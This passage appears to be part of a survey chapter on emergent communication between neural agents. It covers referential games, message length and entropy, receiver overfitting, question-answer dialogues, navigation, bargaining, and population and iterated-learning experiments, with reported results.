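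The noise test shows that the agents could succeed without concepts, but not that they ignored concepts when they saw photographs. Agents that see different pictures of a dog must rely on something that pictures of dogs tend to share. Still, above-chance purity is no longer good evidence that a symbol means "mammal", since agents could also produce it by comparing some visual feature that is common in mammals. In the different-photograph version, only 19 of 100 runs reached 80% success, so the perfect scores that Lazaridou and colleagues reported for it may have depended on favorable starting weights.

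### Sequences and hierarchical codes

Havrylov and Titov, in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, removed both conditions that had let agents succeed with two symbols. Their sender saw only the target, and their receiver had to find it among 128 photographs. Messages could contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. After training on about 74,000 photographs, the agents succeeded in 95.65% of test rounds. By the formula above, this success rate requires more than 1,000 distinct messages, so a few broad contrasts would not have been enough.

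To find out what the messages meant, Havrylov and Titov took the message for a random photograph and collected others that began with the same symbols. Messages that began with 5747 went with pictures of animals, and those that began with 5747, 5747, 7125 went with a particular type of bear. The code therefore seemed to be hierarchical, with each symbol narrowing the category set by the ones before it. The symbol 5747 matched no obvious category when it came third, so a symbol's meaning depended on its place in the message. The sender also had several messages for the same content, much like paraphrases. However, Havrylov and Titov inspected only a small sample of messages about animals and food, too few to tell whether the whole code worked this way.

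A large set of candidates does not guarantee that messages will have conceptual meanings either. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can win this game with a hash, a short code computed from low-level visual detail, perhaps even from individual pixels. Making low-level detail unreliable can discourage this. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, Rodríguez Luna and Hupkes (2020) varied the position, lighting and frequency of objects, and separately added a training objective that favored less effort. These changes led to less redundant codes that conveyed more about the objects themselves and generalized better.

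### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. To test whether agents' messages follow it, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues varied how often each of 1,000 inputs appeared. The most common input came up in 13% of rounds, a thousand times as often as the least common. With 39 symbols, an end marker and a maximum message length of 30, the agents could have given every input its own message of at most two symbols plus the marker. Instead, nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common inputs got the longest ones.

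The researchers traced this to the receiver. Untrained senders did not favor long messages, since they picked symbols and the end marker at random. But when the researchers fed different codes to untrained receivers, the long messages of trained senders produced the most distinct internal states. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart even before the receiver was trained, and the sender was under no pressure to be brief.

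A penalty for each symbol reversed the pattern, though fewer runs succeeded. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) found a better remedy in *LazImpa*. They first tested which symbols mattered by replacing one at a time and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. Only 11% of symbols had an effect, about three per message, and they were all near the end. They then gave their "lazy" sender a length penalty that grows with accuracy, from about 0.001 per symbol at 90% accuracy to 0.064 at 99%, so the agents can find a working code before shortening it. Their "impatient" receiver guesses after every symbol, and its error is averaged over all its guesses, so the sender gains by putting useful symbols first.

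| Code | Average length, weighted by how common each input is |
|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.4 |
| Fixed length penalty | 7.2 |
| Lazy sender and impatient receiver | 3.8 |
| Average of four human languages | 3.6 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

Neither change was enough by itself. With an impatient receiver alone, common inputs got shorter messages, but the average length was still around 20. With a lazy sender alone, messages stayed long because shortening them removed the useful symbols at the end, which lowered accuracy and switched the penalty off again.

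Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, see the cause in the training objective. They show that the usual objective is mathematically equivalent to one that treats all messages as equally likely beforehand. With 39 symbols and a length limit of 30, about 97% of possible messages have the maximum length. In their alternative, the receiver learns which messages to expect, and the objective penalizes the sender for unexpected ones. The resulting codes divided more naturally into word-like segments. However, treating all messages as equally likely adds the same constant to every score, so it allows long messages but doesn't favor them. Untrained receivers' preference for long messages is still needed to explain why agents choose them.

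### Codes that carry little more than the task needs

A long message need not contain much information. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) measured how much information senders convey when they could convey more. In its number game, the sender sees a number made of eight random bits, and the receiver sees some of those bits and must output all eight. The sender has 1,024 symbols, enough to give each of the 256 possible numbers its own symbol. If the receiver is missing three bits, the message needs to carry only those three.

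In successful runs, the messages carried close to this minimum, even though the sender always saw all eight bits. The same was true when the receiver had to sort pairs of handwritten digits into anywhere from 2 to 100 classes. During training, the amount of information in the codes moved toward the minimum, whether it started above or below it. In the Gumbel-Softmax runs, lower temperatures, which make messages more discrete, brought the codes even closer to the minimum.

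The exception was the version in which the receiver saw all eight bits. The messages still carried a lot of information about the number, but shuffling them among rounds barely changed the receiver's answers. The receiver was ignoring the messages, so the sender had no reason to simplify them. Lowe and colleagues had found a similar case in their matrix games.

Kharitonov and colleagues use their result to explain the noise experiment. Naming one of about 500 categories takes almost nine bits, whereas comparing the brightness of two pictures takes only about one. If codes tend to carry the minimum information the game requires, agents will not name the categories unless they have to. Researchers who want a richer language would have to make the task harder, because a larger vocabulary won't help. This conclusion covers only agents that learned to play well. In the number game, about 80% of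 runs with REINFORCE failed, and the analysis excluded them.

### When the receiver overfits

A code can distinguish every object and still be useless for new ones if the receiver can't interpret it. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separated these two problems by splitting the agents' training loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^{*}(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

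Here $X$ is the object and $M$ is the message. $\rho$ gives the probabilities that the receiver assigns to objects after message $m$, and $\rho^{*}$ gives the best probabilities possible with that sender. The information part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect receiver. The co-adaptation part is the extra loss from the actual receiver's mistakes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its probabilities are from the best ones.

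Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the sender uses message A for objects 1 and 2, B for 3 and C for 4. A perfect receiver is left with one bit of uncertainty after A and none after B or C. Since A is sent half the time, the information loss is 0.5 bits. If the actual receiver always understands B and C but assigns 75% probability to object 1 and 25% to object 2 after A, this error adds about 0.1 bits of co-adaptation loss. Training the receiver can remove the co-adaptation loss, but the information loss remains unless the sender changes how it assigns messages to objects.

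In the main experiment, objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The researchers estimated the information loss by freezing the sender and training a new receiver on its messages until it stopped improving. This loss quickly fell to about zero for both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss also fell for training objects, but it rose for new ones. The sender thus had distinct messages for objects it had never seen, but the original receiver had overfitted, learning the training examples too specifically to interpret those messages.

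Overfitting also made the code itself worse. For each code, the researchers trained a new receiver until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. With codes from standard training, these new receivers got 58% of the attributes of unfamiliar objects right. In another version, the researchers reset the original receiver after every change to the sender and retrained it with the same stopping rule. New receivers then got 95% right, and the codes were more compositional. Resetting could have helped for another reason, since a sender whose receiver repeatedly starts over needs a code that is easy to learn. But other measures against overfitting raised the score to 87% without resets, which supports the researchers' explanation.

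The sender benefits from adapting to the receiver. Removing the co-adaptation part from the sender's objective lowered generalization by about 15 percentage points. The harm to the code comes from adapting to a receiver that has overfitted.

The remedy also worked in referential games with images, especially when data was scarce. With 1% of a set of face photographs, generalization rose from 0.39 to 0.69, but with the full set it rose only from 0.94 to 0.97. These gains did not come with a higher score on the usual measure of compositionality. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, likewise found no link between that measure and generalization in image games.

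### Describing a rule

In most of these games, the sender describes something it can see. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), the sender describes a rule that it must first work out. The sender gets two to four examples of a colored grid before and after a change, such as a rotation, a recoloring or an added border. It sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32. The receiver never sees the examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid, getting every cell right.

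The library contained 30 basic operations, which Capone combined into sequences of two or three. Capone held back 212 pairs and 300 triples for testing, but found that most of them produced the same change as something in the training data. For instance, rotating a grid twice by 90 degrees is the same as rotating it once by 180. Only six pairs and 100 triples produced new changes, so testing on all the held-back sequences would have overstated how well the agents generalized.

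On the new triples, agents that learned from reward alone succeeded in 15.8% of rounds, compared with 19.1% for agents trained with gradients through the symbols and 19.2% for agents that exchanged real numbers instead. These rates are low, but they depended on the messages. A new receiver trained on the finished reward-based code solved 11 to 12% of the new triples, compared with 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages among rounds.

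Whether the reward-based code developed depended on how the agents were trained. Capone separately trained the part of the sender that processes the grids. When the sender had to learn to process the grids through the game as well, the success rate with reward alone was 1.7%. When agents trained on single operations, pairs and triples together from the start, the sender sent almost the same message for every rule, and success fell to 2.3%. Starting with single operations prevented this. Adding a version of the signaling objective from Eccles and colleagues also prevented it, and mixed training then reached 15.0% success. The problem never appeared with a different library of 17 operations, and Capone found no way to predict when it would.

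The two kinds of training also produced different codes. In a test with 239 families of rules, an observer could identify the right family from the message 42% of the time with the gradient-based code, but only 9% of the time with the reward-based one. The reward-based code used about 50 different messages for all 239 families. As in the number game, allowing longer messages or a larger vocabulary made little difference.

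### What one-way games leave out

These games usually make it easy to tell how much a message contributed. Without a message, a receiver finds the target half the time among two random candidates and 0.8% of the time among 128, so any higher accuracy must come from communication. In the fruit-and-tools game, by contrast, agents usually chose the better tool even when the channel was blocked.

The restrictions that make success easy to interpret also limit what the agents can learn to say. The receiver's only action is to give an answer, so the agents have no use for requests, warnings or plans. If a message fits two of the candidates, the receiver has to guess, because it can't ask which one the sender means. Because both agents always receive the same reward, these experiments can't test Crawford and Sobel's prediction that messages become vaguer as the agents' interests diverge.

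## Experiments with conversation, movement and bargaining

Researchers have also built games in which the receiver can ask questions, agents move around and act, or the two agents have different goals.

### Questions and answers

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied conversation with a game called Task & Talk. It has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). A round has five steps:

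1. The answerer sees one object, say a red, filled square. The questioner does not see it.
2. The questioner gets one of six tasks, each an ordered pair of attributes, such as shape and color. The answerer does not know which.
3. The questioner sends one symbol, and the answerer replies with one symbol.
4. They repeat this exchange once.
5. The questioner states the two attributes. Both agents earn 1 if it gets both right and lose 10 otherwise.

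Both agents learned with REINFORCE, and each treated the other as part of its environment. The researchers held back a fifth of the objects for testing and tried three combinations of vocabulary and memory. In all three, the agents made no mistakes on the training objects. The last two columns of the table show how they did on the test objects.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first exchange | Both attributes right | At least one right |
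|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, they built a codebook. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. For a red, filled triangle, it might reply 14 and then 31, or 40 and then 1. Two replies allow 4,096 codes, far more than needed for the 64 objects, but the agents share no code for a new object.

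Three question symbols and 12 answer symbols are just enough for one question per attribute and one answer per value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, sending Y for shape and color in either order, and its second symbol had no consistent meaning. The answerer's first reply typically narrowed down the 16 combinations of shape and color, and its second reply identified the exact one. The second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks.

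In the last version, the answerer had four symbols and kept no memory of the first exchange when the second began. To find the shape and color of a red, filled square, the questioner sent Y, and the answerer replied 2, for square. The questioner then sent X, and the answerer replied 4, for red. In either exchange, 1 meant triangle after Y and blue after X.

A questioner that always asks the same two questions for a task can get a perfect score only with one question per attribute. When the task is to report shape and color, four symbols in two exchanges give 16 pairs of replies, exactly as many as there are combinations, so neither reply can depend on style. Each pair of attributes needs two different questions, and there are only three questions for three pairs, so every question has to be used for two pairs. Because the answerer has no memory, its reply to a question such as Y must be the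 same whichever task the questioner has. If Y is used both for shape and color and for shape and style, the reply can depend only on shape. The researchers obtained a compositional code by ruling out nearly every other code that worked, which fits their conclusion that such codes don't appear without an explicit need for them.

The perfect code still did not guarantee good answers about new objects. Most errors came from the answerer, which might name the wrong color even when the questioner had correctly asked about color.

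In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) used the game mainly to study what happens when newcomers replace some of the agents, but they also criticized the test. Kottur and colleagues had reported no variation between runs or test sets, whereas Cogswell and colleagues found considerable variation. With about a dozen test objects, a mistake about one attribute of one object affects four of the six tasks for that object and lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

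A code that is only partly compositional can also pass the original test. For example, if one symbol means "red triangle" and another means "red and filled", together they describe a red, filled triangle that the agents have never seen, although neither symbol means just "red". Cogswell and colleagues therefore made a harder test by withholding every object with certain pairs of values, such as all the green, dotted ones, and accuracy fell sharply. In their experiments with a single pair of agents, removing the answerer's memory made no difference. This is surprising, since an answerer with memory could use other perfect codes, and it suggests that shrinking the vocabulary did more than removing the memory to improve the original results.

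### Agents that move

The questioner in Task & Talk acts only once, when it gives its answer. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel put agents in a flat simulated world with colored landmarks, where they can act at every time step. Each agent has a private goal that specifies an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a landmark and the agent that should perform the action. For example, the red agent may need the blue agent to go to the green landmark, and only the red agent knows this. At each step, agents can move, shift their gaze and send one symbol that everyone receives. Each agent sees the world from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so a term like "top left" would be useless.

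The agents had up to 20 symbols and lost reward for using rare ones. If the agents have sent $N$ symbols so far, and $N_k$ of those were symbol $k$, then sending $k$ again changes the reward by

$$\log \frac{N_k}{N + \alpha - 1}.$$

This amount is normally negative, and the constant $\alpha$ is set in advance. If $\alpha$ is small and agents have sent 1,000 symbols, the penalty is about 1.6 for a symbol they have used 200 times and about 5.3 for one they have used five times. Popular symbols therefore tend to become more popular. With three agents, three actions and three landmarks, there are 27 possible instructions but only nine things to name, so naming each part separately keeps the vocabulary small. Mordatch and Abbeel had first tried capping the vocabulary at a smaller size, but the agents got stuck with codes that combined different concepts in one symbol. With the penalty, agents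 tried many symbols early on and later dropped most of them.

The trained agents had separate symbols for actions and for landmark colors and, in larger groups, for agents. In a typical exchange between two agents, one sent symbols that the researchers labeled GOTO and GREEN. The action came first because the listener could set off toward the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. In groups of three, the order of the symbols varied. When there was only one landmark or one possible action, the agents developed no symbol for it. In testing, agents that exchanged messages scored −0.392, compared with −0.920 for agents that could not communicate and headed for the middle of the landmarks (closer to zero is better).

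The code depended heavily on the training method. All the agents ran the same network, so they were almost certain to share a code, and gradients passed through both their messages and the simulated physics. The agents also earned extra reward for predicting one another's goals from the messages. Mordatch and Abbeel tested the agents with new numbers of agents and landmarks, but they did not withhold combinations of action, landmark and agent from training, as the Task & Talk researchers did with objects. The experiment shows that a pressure to reuse symbols, together with varied tasks, can lead agents to name things separately, but it doesn't show that agents that learn separately would do so.

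In these runs, the agents could not see one another. When the researchers let them see one another and turned off the symbols, an agent would look at a landmark to show its partner where to go. When the partner could see the agent's position but not its gaze, the agent went to the landmark itself to guide it. If the partner could neither see nor hear the agent, the agent pushed it there. The researchers describe examples of these strategies but do not say how often they succeeded.

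Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents that shared no parameters or gradients. Two agents search for items on a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the squares next to it. In the first game, there are two items with different scores, and each agent can learn the score of only one. Both agents have to pick up the better item at the same moment. They can't see each other, but each sends one of four symbols at every step. In the second game, the items appear at different moments while the agents wait, and the agents then have to collect them in that order. They can exchange symbols only when they are side by side, after the items have appeared. The agents succeeded in more than 95% of episodes in both games.

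A simple classifier given only the messages could predict where an item was, and either its score or when it had appeared, more accurately than chance. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues interpret this as displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not here and now. The classifier's accuracy shows that the messages contained this information, but not that the partner used all of it.

### One code for each direction

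In the first foraging game, two agents trained together succeeded in 98.7% of episodes. When the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself, the success rate was 6.5%, because each agent had learned to understand its partner's symbols but not its own.

The agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's fruit-and-tools game likewise had private codes, even though they switched roles at random. An agent never receives its own messages, so the reward does not encourage it to use the same code for sending as for understanding. Two private codes, one for each direction, earn as much reward as a shared one.

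Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tried having agents sometimes play with a copy of themselves during training. They also tried adding a third agent. In the table, similarity is 1 if two agents send identical messages in the same situations.

| Training | Similarity | Success with another agent | Success with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also with copies | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
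| Three agents | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Training agents with copies of themselves and adding a third agent both solved the problem. Playing with a copy solves it directly, because an agent can't succeed unless it understands its own messages. A third agent probably helps because agents can't see who they are playing with, and reading one code is simpler than working out which of two is in use. The two-agent pairs had looked like the best communicators until Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired agents with copies of themselves.

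### Messages about the sender

In most referential games, the sender describes objects that exist independently of it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, asked whether agents would send messages about themselves, as a first step toward studying machine consciousness, though they take no position on whether their agents experience anything. Each of two agents has a private state (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, it must choose one action based on its own state and another based on its partner's. It can send one of six symbols or stay silent.

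Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91.1% of the time with messages and 33.3% of the time, the chance rate, without them. The messages carried much more information about the sender's state than about the receiver's. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that the task more or less guarantees this, because the receiver needs to know the sender's state and can't see it. The messages did not encode who was speaking, but the receiver didn't need that information because it got its partner's symbols through a separate input.

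The task did not determine which symbol stood for which state. Wu and Xiao paired senders with receivers from different training runs in 90 combinations, and on average the messages did not help. In 51 combinations, they made performance worse than it was without messages, because the receivers interpreted the symbols using a different code.

Letting agents check their own messages produced a less predictable result. Each agent received a copy of its previous symbol, but noise replaced the copy with a random symbol a quarter of the time. Agents also received a small penalty for sending a symbol. When the researchers deliberately made the copy wrong, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. Changing the copy of its partner's symbol had almost no effect. Agents that received copies of their own symbols from other episodes learned to ignore them, so the agent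 was not simply reacting to an extra input. In another version, the agents received both symbols in random order and without labels. Changing an agent's own symbol then raised its chance of speaking by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 for changing its partner's, so the agents had largely learned which symbol was theirs.

This resembles a person repeating something that came out wrong, but its strength varied between pairs. With ordinary noise instead of forced errors, only three of ten pairs often spoke again after a wrong copy, and two hardly ever did.

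### Bargaining

In the earlier games, the agents gain or lose together. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, instead had two agents bargain over how to divide a pile of peppers, cherries and strawberries, a task adapted from one in which people bargained in English. Each agent values each type of item from 0 to 10 and does not know its partner's values. On its turn, an agent can accept its partner's latest proposal or make a new one, and it can also send a string of symbols. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varies at random between four and ten, because if the limit were known, one agent could wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

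A proposal is binding, since the partner can accept it. The symbols are cheap talk, meaning that they don't commit the sender to anything and the partner can't verify them. The researchers could hide either channel. When they hid the proposals, an agent had to decide whether to accept a division it couldn't see. Self-interested agents learned to maximize their own reward, while prosocial agents learned to maximize the two agents' combined reward. The table shows the combined reward as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

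| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In bargaining experiments by Cao and colleagues, self-interested agents learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. When they could exchange only symbols, they did no better than with no channel at all. They took turns claiming everything, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages. It was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% when it was given blank messages.

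For prosocial agents, the figures were 26% and 81%. Both agents could send symbols, but the second became the speaker and the first the listener. Only the second revealed its values, and the first apparently used them to work out a good division. Messages raised the score only from 0.95 to 0.99, because prosocial agents already do well without communicating. They don't care who gets what, so one agent can take everything it values at all. When proposals were visible as well, the score fell below that of agents with no channel, which Cao and colleagues suspect was a training problem.

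In another experiment, one agent trained with ten others, some of them prosocial. When that agent was self-interested, it got close to its maximum from prosocial partners, especially if it could identify them. When proposals were visible and only one of the ten partners was prosocial, knowing its partner's identity raised its share from 0.81 to 0.96. Prosocial agents are therefore easy to exploit, which is a reason to be cautious about using fully cooperative experiments as models of human conversation.

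Cao and colleagues concluded that agents have to cooperate for language to emerge. They thought this agreed with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. In Crawford and Sobel's model, however, a biased sender communicates less, and stops entirely only when its bias is large. Bargaining also differs from that model because both sides have private information and several chances to speak.

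Another possible explanation for the failure is that players can get stuck ignoring all messages, even when their interests are identical. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares it to a channel that trained agents ignore. In the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, fully cooperative agents also failed to communicate without extra training objectives. Self-interested agents that don't communicate may therefore have nothing to gain from it, or they may just not have learned to.

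Later experiments point to both causes. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that standard learning methods do produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict, and that the amount depends on how much their interests overlap. It also revisits the negotiation game and finds that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. A slight change to the game got competing agents to communicate.

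In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained two independent learners to play Crawford and Sobel's game. The learners settled into equilibria, and messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew. At intermediate levels of bias, messages were as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium. Neither agent was prosocial, and the result is about as close as an experiment has come to the theory's prediction.

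Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied nearly the same game but got a different result. Their sender learned by Q-learning, while the receiver always knew the sender's current rule and responded optimally. They proved that no code is stable when the sender is biased. In simulations, the sender used one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it revealed nearly everything but kept changing its code. Whenever each state had its own message, a sender that wanted a higher action gained by using the message for the next state up. The receiver then adjusted, and the sender exaggerated again. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

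This does not refute the theory, which covers only equilibria. But the two studies differ on whether learning converges, possibly because the receiver learns by trial and error in the first study and adapts instantly in the second.

Calvano and colleagues also found that agents with identical interests fall slightly short of perfect communication if the sender keeps experimenting. Suppose that states range evenly from 0 to 1 and that the sender picks a message at random 10% of the time. The receiver should respond to the message for 0.9 by choosing 0.86, because the message might be random and the average state is 0.5. A sender in state 0.9 then does better by exaggerating a little. Senders can't exaggerate beyond the ends of the range, so several states there end up with the same message. Even so, any stable code in their main setup achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

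### What the messages contributed

Agents in these settings can communicate things that a referential game doesn't call for, such as requests, reports of past events and offers that may be misleading. Peters argues that fully cooperative settings often lead to oversimplified codes suited to one narrow task, and expects partly shared goals to produce more versatile codes. The bargaining results don't yet support this, since the self-interested agents communicated less than the prosocial ones.

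Richer settings also make it harder to tell what the messages contributed. In a simple referential game, researchers can calculate how often a receiver would be right without messages. For foraging or bargaining, they have to train agents without a communication channel to get this baseline. Cao and colleagues did this and found that prosocial agents score 0.95 without messages.

Agents may still communicate when their symbols are turned off. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained foragers without messages and compared them with the usual agents, which had messages but could not see each other. They used only episodes in which both items had high scores, because otherwise an agent that saw a score of 222 out of 250 could guess that its item was the better one. Agents with messages succeeded in 85% of these episodes. Agents without messages succeeded in 40% if they could not see each other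 and 60% if they could. The visible agents were apparently reading each other's movements, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents followed a gaze. Comparing only visible agents, with and without symbols, would therefore measure what symbols add to watching a partner, which may be much less than what they can convey by themselves.

A more direct method is to change one message and observe what the partner does, which follows Lowe and colleagues' requirement that a message affect its receiver. Wu and Xiao forced an error in an agent's copy of its own symbol and let the agent respond. They then delivered either that response or a symbol the same agent had sent in another episode. The real response improved the partner's accuracy more than the substitute did, and this gain was 25 percentage points larger after an error at step 1 than without an error. The difference fell to 8 points for an error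 at step 2 and to about 1 point at step 3, by which time the partner usually knew the agent's state already.

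## Experiments with populations and generations

The two foragers trained by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues could interpret each other's symbols but not their own. A pair can keep such a private code indefinitely because no other agent has to learn it. The code earns full reward once the partner has learned it, however irregular it is.

Researchers have tried two ways of encouraging agents to develop shared, regular codes. If agents keep changing partners, each symbol has to work with several partners, and one common code is simpler than a separate code for each. If new agents keep replacing old ones, the code also has to be learnable from limited experience, which should favor regular codes over arbitrary ones.

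### A third agent and contact between groups

In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested the effect of changing partners in a game where every agent both sends and receives messages. Two agents each see a random half of an image of a colored shape and pick one of ten captions. They exchange strings of zeros and ones, then pick again. The reward depends on how much their choices improve.

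Two agents trained only with each other did well together, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 10% of the time, the chance rate. In groups of three to ten, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others, and increasing the group size beyond three brought no further improvement. At every group size, each agent needed about 150,000 to 200,000 games before the group averaged 75% success. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, three agents trained together likewise came to use signals in nearly the same way, and they recovered when a fourth agent joined.

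Graesser and colleagues then trained two groups of ten agents separately and connected some of their members. Agents that never met anyone from the other group still learned to communicate with it, because members who had met the other group passed the new code on to them. When games between groups were twice as common as games within them, the success rate between groups after 200,000 games was 42% with a tenth of the possible pairs connected and 66% with a fifth. Connecting three-quarters brought no further gain.

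When one group was clearly larger, its code almost completely replaced the other. Groups of equal or nearly equal size ended up with a mixture that users of either old code could partly understand. Graesser and colleagues compare this mixture to a creole, a language that arises from contact between others, partly because it was less complex than the codes it came from. They measure complexity by how unpredictable an agent's choice of message is, so the result shows that the agents had fewer ways of saying the same thing but doesn't show that their grammar was simpler.

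With five groups in a chain, neighboring groups understood each other almost as well as members of the same group, while the groups at the two ends succeeded in communicating with each other at close to the chance rate. When every group had contact with every other, these differences disappeared.

### Iterated learning

The idea of using newcomers comes from research on human language. From the late 1990s, Simon Kirby and other language evolution researchers developed iterated learning, first in computer simulations and later in experiments with people. Each learner picks up a code from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. An arbitrary name disappears if the next learner never masters it, but a rule such as "the first symbol gives the color" can survive because many examples illustrate it. The easiest code to learn would use one message for everything, so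 the learners also need a reason to use different messages for different things.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted this method to neural networks, with Kirby as a coauthor. Their agents played a referential game with 64 objects, one for each combination of two attributes with eight values each. A generation has five steps:

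1. The program creates a new sender and a new receiver with random weights.
2. The sender trains for a limited time on objects paired with the previous sender's messages. The first generation gets random pairs.
3. The receiver learns by playing with this sender, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Both agents play and learn by REINFORCE, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
5. The sender describes every object, and the program saves the results for the next generation.

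The second step has to stop at the right time. A new sender learns the regular parts of a code before the exceptions, so for a while its messages are more regular than its teacher's. If it trains for too long, it copies the exceptions as well. Ren and colleagues measured regularity by topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages. After about 80 generations, topographic similarity was 0.20 with 100 rounds of training in this step, 0.94 with 2,000 and 0.84 with 8,000.

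To find out which agent mattered, the researchers replaced only one of them or neither. All versions did well on training objects, but their accuracy on objects withheld from training varied widely.

| Replaced in each generation | 8 objects withheld | 32 objects withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Receiver | 9% | 12% |
| Sender | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

Replacing the receiver had little effect by itself but helped a lot when the sender was also new. The main benefit therefore came from passing the code from one sender to the next.

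Across the training settings Ren and colleagues tested, topographic similarity correlated at 0.93 with accuracy on withheld objects. This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues that compositionality and generalization were unrelated. But Ren and colleagues deliberately included settings where new agents trained for too short or too long, which could have lowered both topographic similarity and accuracy without either affecting the other.

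### Ease of teaching

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, kept one sender and replaced only its receiver. They first confirmed that new receivers learn a perfectly compositional code much faster than shuffled versions of it. They then trained a sender with 50 receivers in turn, for 6,000 steps each, and compared it with a sender that had the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. The game had 32 objects and two-symbol messages, and the receiver chose among five candidates.

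Senders communicated successfully about 97% of the time, both with new receivers and with a permanent one. With new receivers, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 over training and the code became easier to teach, whereas with a permanent receiver, similarity fell to 0.51 and the code became harder to teach. The difference is small but reliable, since Li and Bowling repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

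Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers of different ages to strengthen the effect, but it weakened it. With ten receivers replaced one at a time, similarity stayed around 0.56. When all ten were replaced at once, it rose to 0.59 again. Their explanation is that a sender changes its code only after a sharp drop in success. Replacing its only receiver cuts success to 20%, the chance rate, whereas replacing one of ten cuts it only to about 82%. After the larger drop, the sender earns less reward from its old code, so it responds more to a part of its training objective that favors random choices. It may then find a code that a new receiver learns more easily.

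This explanation weakens the case that ease of teaching shapes the code. When Li and Bowling halved the weight on random choices, new receivers no longer made a visible difference. The benefit may therefore come partly from getting the sender to abandon a bad code, which could be possible without new receivers.

### Replacing members of a population

Cogswell and colleagues added newcomers without a separate teaching step. Five questioners and five answerers played Task & Talk in random pairs, and at regular intervals new agents replaced one questioner and one answerer. The newcomers learned the existing code only because using it earned reward.

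On the harder test, which withholds whole pairs of values, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Populations with replacement did better than every baseline without it, whether the researchers replaced the oldest, the worst or random agents. Populations without replacement usually did better than single pairs of agents, but the advantage was clear in only two of the four combinations of vocabulary and memory.

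The researchers also checked whether old agents passed the code to new ones. In one eighth-generation population, a recently added answerer already had a partly compositional code, while an answerer of about the same age from an isolated pair did not. The new answerer's code closely resembled an older answerer's and led to the same mistakes, such as errors about green circles. Answerers never exchange messages with one another, so the new one must have learned the code through the questioners' reactions.

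Which codes newcomers learn easily depends on their design and what they observe. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents communicated the numbers of two kinds of objects. Compositional codes took over when the input was an image or listed the two numbers separately, but not when the same numbers were encoded in a third way. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, let the agents change along with the code. In populations of 16 senders and 16 receivers, they replaced the worst agents with newcomers whose network designs differed slightly from those of the best. This improved every measure more than using newcomers with a fixed design.

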